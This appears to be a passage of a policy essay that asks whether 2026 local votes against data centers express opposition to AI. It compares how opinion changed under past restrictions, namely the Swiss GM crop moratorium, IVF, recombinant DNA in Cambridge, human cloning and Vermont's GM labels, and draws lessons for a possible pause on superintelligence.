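As Ballotpedia describes the measures, their limits depend on things like size, location and cost, and none depends on what the computers do. In Grove City, Ohio, a project now needs voters' approval if it would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or use over half a million gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the threshold is a cost of $450 million, and it applies to one particular site. A large data center that streamed films would face the same limits as one that trained AI models. If the people who drafted these measures had mainly wanted to restrict AI, they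 might have tried to distinguish between the two, although a town would have trouble checking what the computers were running.

Researchers could measure how much AI adds to the opposition by describing the same building to everyone, with the same noise, power use and water use. They would tell a random half that it would train AI and the other half that it would store bank records. Any difference in opposition would be due to AI. There may be one, since the share who preferred no data center in the AI Policy Institute's survey fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included AI guardrails.

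### Were these votes against AI?

The votes could reasonably be read as a demand to restrict AI. A town cannot control what a company in another state trains, so a resident who wants AI to slow down can do little at the local ballot box except vote against the buildings it needs. For that resident, a ban on data centers might be the closest available substitute for a limit on AI itself.

The elections for governor lend some support to this reading. Stock and Thornton (2026) report in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* that newly elected governors in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had promised to stop or pause data center construction statewide. Those in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. Someone who objects only to a noisy building nearby has little reason to stop one 300 miles away. But a distant data center can still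 raise that person's electricity prices, and people choose a governor for many reasons.

Investors expected the results to hurt the technology industry. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4% on the Thursday after the election. That fall is evidence about the likely effects of the votes, not about what voters intended, since a town that bans a data center to protect its water also makes AI slightly harder to build.

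The case against treating the votes as a judgment on AI is stronger. Residents who reject a data center can keep using chatbots that run elsewhere, and they will still benefit if AI leads to new medical treatments. They give up local benefits, mainly jobs and tax revenue. Voting to accept that loss shows more commitment than answering a poll, and it indicates how much residents value their surroundings. But we can't infer from it whether they would give up better AI to make the world safer.

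The places that voted were also unusual. Ohio and Illinois accounted for 28 of the 41 measures, and each has more than 200 operating data centers. Pennsylvania, Texas and Virginia have the most proposed capacity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research described in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026). None of the three had a measure on the November ballot.

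More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials, so many votes took place because opponents had already organized. Opponents in Wilmington needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and submitted 1,529. A campaign that can collect that many already has much of the support it needs to win. Where residents are happy for the council to approve a data center, nobody has a reason to demand a vote.

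Selection did not always favor restriction, because some opponents of data centers never got a vote. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Petitioners in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 signatures but needed about 5,000, which may mean that fewer people there cared.

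Selection therefore probably made the margins larger than they would be in typical towns. It is unlikely to have created the majorities, because national polls also find that most people don't want a data center nearby.

### No direct vote on AI development

No state or country seems to have held a popular vote on whether companies may develop more powerful AI. Even statewide ballot measures about data centers are rare, and only two had appeared in the US by August 2026, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). In Ohio, campaigners proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts and had until July 1 to collect 413,487 valid signatures. Ohioans decided 21 measures in November, but all were local, so the amendment was not among them.

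Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on data center construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. That bill also concerned buildings rather than AI models. California would be an obvious place for a direct vote on AI development, because its citizens can put proposed laws on the statewide ballot and both OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

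## What happens to opinion after a restriction is in place

The five-year moratorium on GM farming that Swiss voters approved in 2005 is still in force, but this doesn't prove that the Swiss have a lasting preference for it. A restriction can also survive because people have no experience of the banned product, and so no occasion to change their minds about it, or because farmers, companies or officials have come to depend on the restriction.

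If public support keeps a rule in place, polls should show steady majorities for it, and politicians should drop it when those majorities disappear. If support depends partly on inexperience with the product, opinion should shift once people use it or see what it does for others. If groups that benefit from the rule help keep it in place, the official reasons for it may change while the rule stays the same, and it may outlast the public opinion that produced it.

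### Five renewals of the Swiss moratorium

The moratorium was due to end on November 27, 2010. Parliament has extended it five times, and voters have had no direct say since 2005.

| Parliament's decision | New end date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | November 27, 2013 | Wait for a national research program; write rules for growing GM and other crops side by side |
| March 2013 | November 27, 2017 | Public rejection of GM crops; GM-free farming as a mark of quality |
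| June 2017 | December 31, 2021 | The same |
| 2022 | December 31, 2025 | Legal questions about gene editing; wait to see what the EU does |
| June 2025 | December 31, 2030 | Time to pass new rules on gene-edited plants |

Most of these details come from the *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), the Swiss Federal Council's message to parliament about the fourth extension. *Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* (Isliker, Fischer and Hettich, 2026) gives the reason for the fifth.

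The research program reported in 2012 that GM plants carry no greater risks in principle than conventionally bred ones. Parliament extended the moratorium the next year anyway, as the Swiss government later acknowledged. Isliker and colleagues, legal scholars at the University of St. Gallen, argue that the moratorium has become disproportionate and that scientific uncertainty can no longer justify it. Their argument is strong on safety, but it doesn't address objections to seed patents or to GM pollen in organic fields.

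The lower house approved the latest extension of the moratorium by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025), and Swissinfo reports that nobody in the upper house voted against it. A parliamentary committee had asked for only two more years, but the government, which had urged voters to reject the moratorium in 2005, argued for five.

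The Swiss moratorium on growing GM crops would have lapsed if parliament had done nothing, so each renewal required a new majority. Its survival is therefore better evidence of political support than the survival of a law with no end date. Opponents could also have forced a referendum on any of the extensions by collecting 50,000 signatures, but no referendum took place. They may have expected to lose, or thought a campaign was not worth the money when few Swiss farmers wanted to plant GM seed.

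### What the Swiss have told pollsters

No pollster seems to have asked the same question about the moratorium at every renewal. The Eurobarometer, a series of surveys for the European Commission, is a partial substitute. Among Swiss people with an opinion, the share who agreed that GM food should be encouraged fell from 34% in 1996 to 20% in early 2010, shortly before the first extension. Gene technology became more popular during the 1998 referendum campaign, but that gain does not seem to have lasted for GM food.

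In September 2021, the research institute gfs.bern polled 1,010 voters for swiss-food.ch, a platform financed by the seed companies Syngenta and Bayer. *Survey on extending the moratorium on gene technology* (Keller, 2021) reports that a clear majority supported an extension. VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium* puts that majority at 79% and says that 73% rejected GM crops. VLOG, a trade body for GM-free food, had an obvious reason to publicize these figures, but the poll's sponsors would have preferred the opposite result, which makes the findings more credible.

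The difference between 56% in the 2005 referendum and 79% in the poll does not establish that support grew. A yes vote in the referendum was a vote to change the law, while a yes in the poll meant support for keeping it as it was. Referendum voters had also just been through a campaign against the moratorium, unlike the poll's respondents.

The poll is harder to interpret on gene editing, which changes a plant's genes at a chosen place, often without adding any from another species. VLOG says that almost half of respondents did not understand the term. After the interviewers explained it, two-thirds said the methods were useful for farming. Campaigners against GM crops complained that the explanation left out the risks. The complaint deserves attention because the poll's sponsors would have welcomed this result.

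Keller reports that most respondents thought a general ban on gene editing made little sense and preferred to judge each use separately. Most also thought Switzerland could wait until scientists knew more. They liked edited plants that would need less pesticide but rejected editing coffee plants to remove the caffeine, whereas someone with a protected value against altering genes would have rejected both.

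The government has relied on weaker evidence than this. In its 2021 message, it told parliament that the public's view of the risks had not changed since 2016. It cited a survey from 2015 and 2019 results from Smartvote, a website that compares voters' views with those of candidates. The 2015 survey can't show what people thought after 2016, and Smartvote doesn't draw a random sample. The government may have been right, but parliament was extending a restriction justified partly by public opinion without good evidence of what the public wanted.

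### Who benefits from the moratorium

The list of organizations that support the moratorium has hardly changed. The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* reports that before the first extension, all the cantons and the farmers', consumer and environmental organizations favored it, while researchers and some business groups opposed it. When the government consulted on the fourth extension, 80% of the 116 bodies that gave a view supported it, including all 25 cantons that replied. The federal biosafety committee opposed it. Most research organizations took no position, saying that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

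Farmers can use the absence of GM crops to justify the high price of Swiss food, and the government has given this as a reason for the moratorium. VLOG's managing director said in 2021 that genetic engineering and Swiss alpine cheese "simply do not fit". Yet Isliker and colleagues list two rennets, the enzymes that curdle milk for cheese, among the products approved for use in Swiss food, so marketing depends more on shoppers' image of the food than on a complete absence of gene technology.

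This interest partly predates the moratorium, since the farmers' union campaigned for the moratorium in 2005 with sales in mind, but producers have since had two decades to build brands on it. Other businesses have an interest in looser rules. The Swiss business federation economiesuisse objected in *Gentech-Moratorium* (2025) that the latest extension would block innovation, and the supermarket chain Migros has asked for easier approval of some gene-edited plants.

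The Swiss could have gained experience of GM food despite the moratorium, which does not cover field trials or GM products sold as food or animal feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the biosafety committee SECB. But supermarkets have stocked hardly any GM food. Field trials are slow to start because preparing an application takes about six months and getting a decision takes another six. The moratorium was supposed to give scientists time to learn, but Isliker and colleagues say that applied research has become less attractive in Switzerland because it has no prospect of leading to a crop that farmers can grow.

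In 2025 the government proposed exempting gene-edited plants from the moratorium if they contain no genes from unrelated species. Campaigners against GM crops were already collecting signatures for a popular initiative. They had gathered 133,000 by early 2026 (Swissinfo, *Anti‑GMO farming campaign gathers 133,000 signatures in Switzerland*) and eventually submitted 137,000 (Swissinfo, *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*). The initiative would require labels on GM products and a full risk assessment of every genetically engineered organism, protect GM-free farming, and restrict patents.

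These are mandatory standards rather than another moratorium, so even the moratorium's strongest supporters are preparing for its end. About one in 40 Swiss voters signed, which is enough to force a vote but too few to predict the result. It would be the first national vote on GM crops since 2005, and it would show whether the public still supports strict limits after hearing a campaign against them.

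### European opinion on GM food since the 1990s

Eurobarometer respondents across the EU answered the same question. The table shows the share who agreed that GM food should be encouraged, leaving out people with no opinion.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
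| Germany | 47% | 42% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Austria | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 23% |

In 2010, support was generally higher in countries where farmers grew GM crops than in those with bans. But the changes over time don't fit well with the idea that experience makes people more accepting, or that bans make them more fearful. Spanish farmers have grown GM corn since 1998, yet support in Spain fell by 31 points, more than in France, which banned the crop in 2008. In Austria, which has had bans since the 1990s, support ended almost where it began. Most Spanish GM corn goes into animal feed, so Spanish shoppers may have had no more contact with it than Austrian shoppers.

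Europeans had not turned against biotechnology as a whole. CORDIS's *Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds* reports that optimism fell to 41% in 1999 but had returned to roughly its 1991 level by 2005. In the 2010 survey, 63% approved of embryonic stem cell research.

Opinion also depended on which genes a plant received. The 2010 survey described two ways of making apples resistant to disease so that they would need less pesticide. Only 33% wanted to encourage adding a gene from another species, such as a bacterium, but 55% wanted to encourage adding a gene from wild apples. Both methods had the same benefit, so part of the objection to GM food must have been to mixing unrelated species.

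More recent surveys have measured people's concerns about food. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favors biotechnology, pointed out that 66% of Europeans were concerned about GM ingredients in 2010 and 27% in 2019, and concluded that concern had more than halved. The campaign group GMWatch called this a delusion. Its objection has some merit because the questions differed. In 2010, interviewers asked how worried people were about each item in turn, while in 2019 people picked their main concerns from a list. Someone fairly worried about GM food could have picked pesticides and antibiotics instead.

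The latest of these surveys covered 26,370 people across the EU in spring 2025 and was conducted for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks. When people chose their concerns from a list, 39% chose pesticide residues (EFSA, 2025) and 9% chose genome editing (Ingredients Network). GM food was not among the three most common answers when people described their concerns without a list.

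These figures measure salience. They suggest that few Europeans now think about GM food unless someone raises it, but not that they accept it. When asked directly in the 2010 Eurobarometer, 61% of EU citizens opposed encouraging GM food and 23% were in favor.

### New rules for gene-edited plants

The EU has now relaxed part of its GM law. According to the European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted new rules on June 17, 2026, that will apply from July 17, 2028. The rules cover plants made by editing existing genes or adding genes from the same or a closely related species. Once officials verify that a plant has only simple changes of this kind, the law will treat it like a conventional plant. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, an authorization and a GM label.

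Lawmakers drew much the same line between species as respondents had in the question about apples, but that doesn't mean the public asked for the change. Breeders and scientists had been pressing for it since 2018, when the EU's highest court ruled that the strict GM rules applied to gene editing. Politicians also risk little by relaxing a rule that few voters are thinking about, which may have helped.

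The EU's decision puts pressure on Switzerland, which gets much of its seed from EU countries. Schuller writes in *Gentech* that the Swiss reacted in familiar ways, with industry groups praising the decision and both sides calling for action in Switzerland.

### Test-tube babies before and after 1978

Opinion on in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, changed much faster. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said that producing babies this way was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England in July 1978. Within weeks, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favored the procedure and fewer than 30% opposed it. About half said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. In 2024, 82% told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable.

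The two early polls used different questions, so we can't tell from them how much of the change happened in 1978 or how much was due to the birth. A person can also believe that something offends God and still not want to forbid it. But some doctors and ethicists had warned that the procedure might produce damaged children, and the birth was evidence against that. It also gave the public a healthy baby and two happy parents to think of.

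American policy did not follow public opinion. From 1975, federal rules required an ethics board to review IVF research before the government could pay for it. The board concluded in 1979 that such research could be acceptable, but the government let the board lapse the next year, which left nobody to give the required approval. This blocked federal funding until Congress removed the requirement in 1993, 15 years after Gallup had found majority support for IVF. Private clinics offered the treatment in the meantime, so most couples who wanted it had little reason to fight the funding rule.

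### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines based on this approach in 1976.

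That summer, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci demanded that the city stop it. The city council imposed a moratorium on such experiments and appointed a review board of local residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977, the board recommended allowing the research with stricter safeguards than the federal ones, and in February the council passed a law that did so.

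There seem to be no polls of Cambridge residents from before and after the dispute, so it isn't clear how far the public changed its mind. In a 1986 survey for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, about two-thirds of Americans expected genetic engineering to make life better. By then, bacteria with an added human gene were producing insulin for people with diabetes.

Both moratoria were short, and each came with a process for deciding what would replace it. Researchers could then begin with safer experiments and relax the precautions as evidence accumulated. Swiss law requires similar stages for GM plants, from closed laboratories to field trials to the market, but the country's moratorium blocks the last stage. Unlike the interests in Switzerland, those in Cambridge also favored lifting the restriction. Harvard wanted the laboratory, and biotechnology companies soon moved to the city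 and employed people.

### Human cloning

Most Americans still consider human cloning morally wrong. When Gallup first asked about it in 2001, 88% held this view, and roughly eight in ten or more have held it since. Animal cloning has also remained unpopular, but about a third of Americans accept it.

A national ban can't explain this, because the United States has no federal law against cloning a human being, although some states prohibit it. Inexperience might explain it. Nobody is known to have produced a cloned child, so people are judging cloning without having seen the result, as they judged IVF in 1969. The birth of a healthy cloned baby might change some minds.

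The birth of a healthy cloned baby would probably change opinion less than the first IVF birth did in 1978. IVF offered infertile couples something they badly wanted and could not get any other way, whereas most people who might consider cloning can already have children through IVF or with donated eggs or sperm. A healthy birth also would not answer the objection that a child should not begin life as a copy of someone else.

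### Vermont's label on GM food

Vermont tried a much weaker restriction in July 2016, when it became the first US state to require labels on GM food. Opponents had long argued that shoppers would take the labels as a warning and become more afraid of GM food.

In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys of Vermont residents from before and after the state's GM labeling law with national surveys from the same period. Opposition to GM food in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the national trend. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give shoppers a sense of control. Shoppers who can avoid a product may see it as less of a threat, and those who find the label on a familiar cereal may conclude that the cereal has done them no harm.

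The evidence comes from one state, where other events could have affected opinion, and the state and national data come from separate surveys. Congress also overrode the law within weeks. Some food companies had already put labels on packages across the country, so the difference between Vermont and the nation would understate the labels' effect. The study is evidence against the prediction that this label would frighten people, but it doesn't show that every label reassures them.

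### Why some opinions lasted

Opposition faded when a technology gave identifiable people something they wanted, as IVF and insulin did, but lasted when most people saw nothing to gain, as with GM food in Europe and human cloning. The length of a ban seems to have mattered less. Americans have opposed human cloning for decades without a national ban, and Spaniards turned against GM food while Spanish farmers were growing it.

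Contact with a technology can change opinion only if people notice it. Vermonters who read a GM label learn that they are eating GM food, but Spaniards who eat pork from pigs raised on GM corn get no such notice. The experience also has to bear on people's reason for objecting. The health of Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF, was relevant to the fear that IVF would harm children, but years of safe GM harvests don't address an objection to corporate control of seeds.

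These cases can't prove the pattern. There are few of them, and historians remember them partly because they ended so clearly. Public opinion could also have shaped the policy rather than the reverse, since governments are more likely to allow a technology that people already like.

The Swiss moratorium has probably drawn on all three sources of support. Most people favored it in every poll, few had knowingly eaten GM food, and farmers benefited financially. Without a poll that follows the same people as they gain experience of GM food, we cannot tell whether public support alone would have sustained the moratorium.

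### What carries over to AI

People would keep using today's AI during a pause on more powerful systems, so their opinions could still change. So far, familiarity has not made people more accepting of AI, as it seems to have done with IVF. Quinnipiac found that Americans used AI more in 2026 than in 2025 and expected more harm from it. Infertile couples choose IVF for one purpose, while people encounter AI at work, in search results and in their children's homework, whether or not they asked for it. If Vermont is a guide, showing people where companies use AI and letting them turn it off might reduce opposition more than advertising its benefits would.

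Experience with today's AI may also be a poor guide to superintelligence. A failed first attempt at IVF would have been a tragedy for one family, and doctors could have stopped. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, nobody can safely build one to find out whether the public would come to accept it. Staged testing like that after Asilomar could provide some evidence, but only if weaker systems in a laboratory behave much like stronger ones outside it.

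Opposition to superintelligence that lasts under a prohibition would be ambiguous evidence of a considered preference, because it might last only for lack of any experience to test it. But someone who opposes building superintelligence because they understand that doing so could be irreversible has a considered preference, even with no experience of it.

The Swiss moratorium cost Swiss farmers little, and seed companies could still sell to other countries. A broad pause on AI, by contrast, would hit the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies, which would have good reason to fight every renewal. Workers whose jobs it protected and inspectors who enforced it might come to defend the pause, but they would need time to organize. Switzerland could also keep GM crops out of its fields whatever its neighbors did, but a national pause on AI would be harder to justify if rival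 countries kept developing AI.

The Swiss case is also relevant to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which would lift its prohibition only when there is broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public buy-in. In Switzerland, the main scientific finding came in 2012, and public skepticism then became a leading reason to continue the restriction. The government sometimes supported that reason with old or unrepresentative data. A prohibition on superintelligence could likewise last for decades after scientists were satisfied, or end because of one badly worded poll. To prevent this, the *Statement* would have to specify in advance what question the public must answer and how large a majority is enough.

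Some local limits will come up for renewal much sooner. Three towns in Maine approved six-month moratoria on data centers in November 2026, which should run out during 2027. Researchers could survey residents now and when the moratoria expire to learn whether support had changed and whether residents had learned more about data centers in the meantime.
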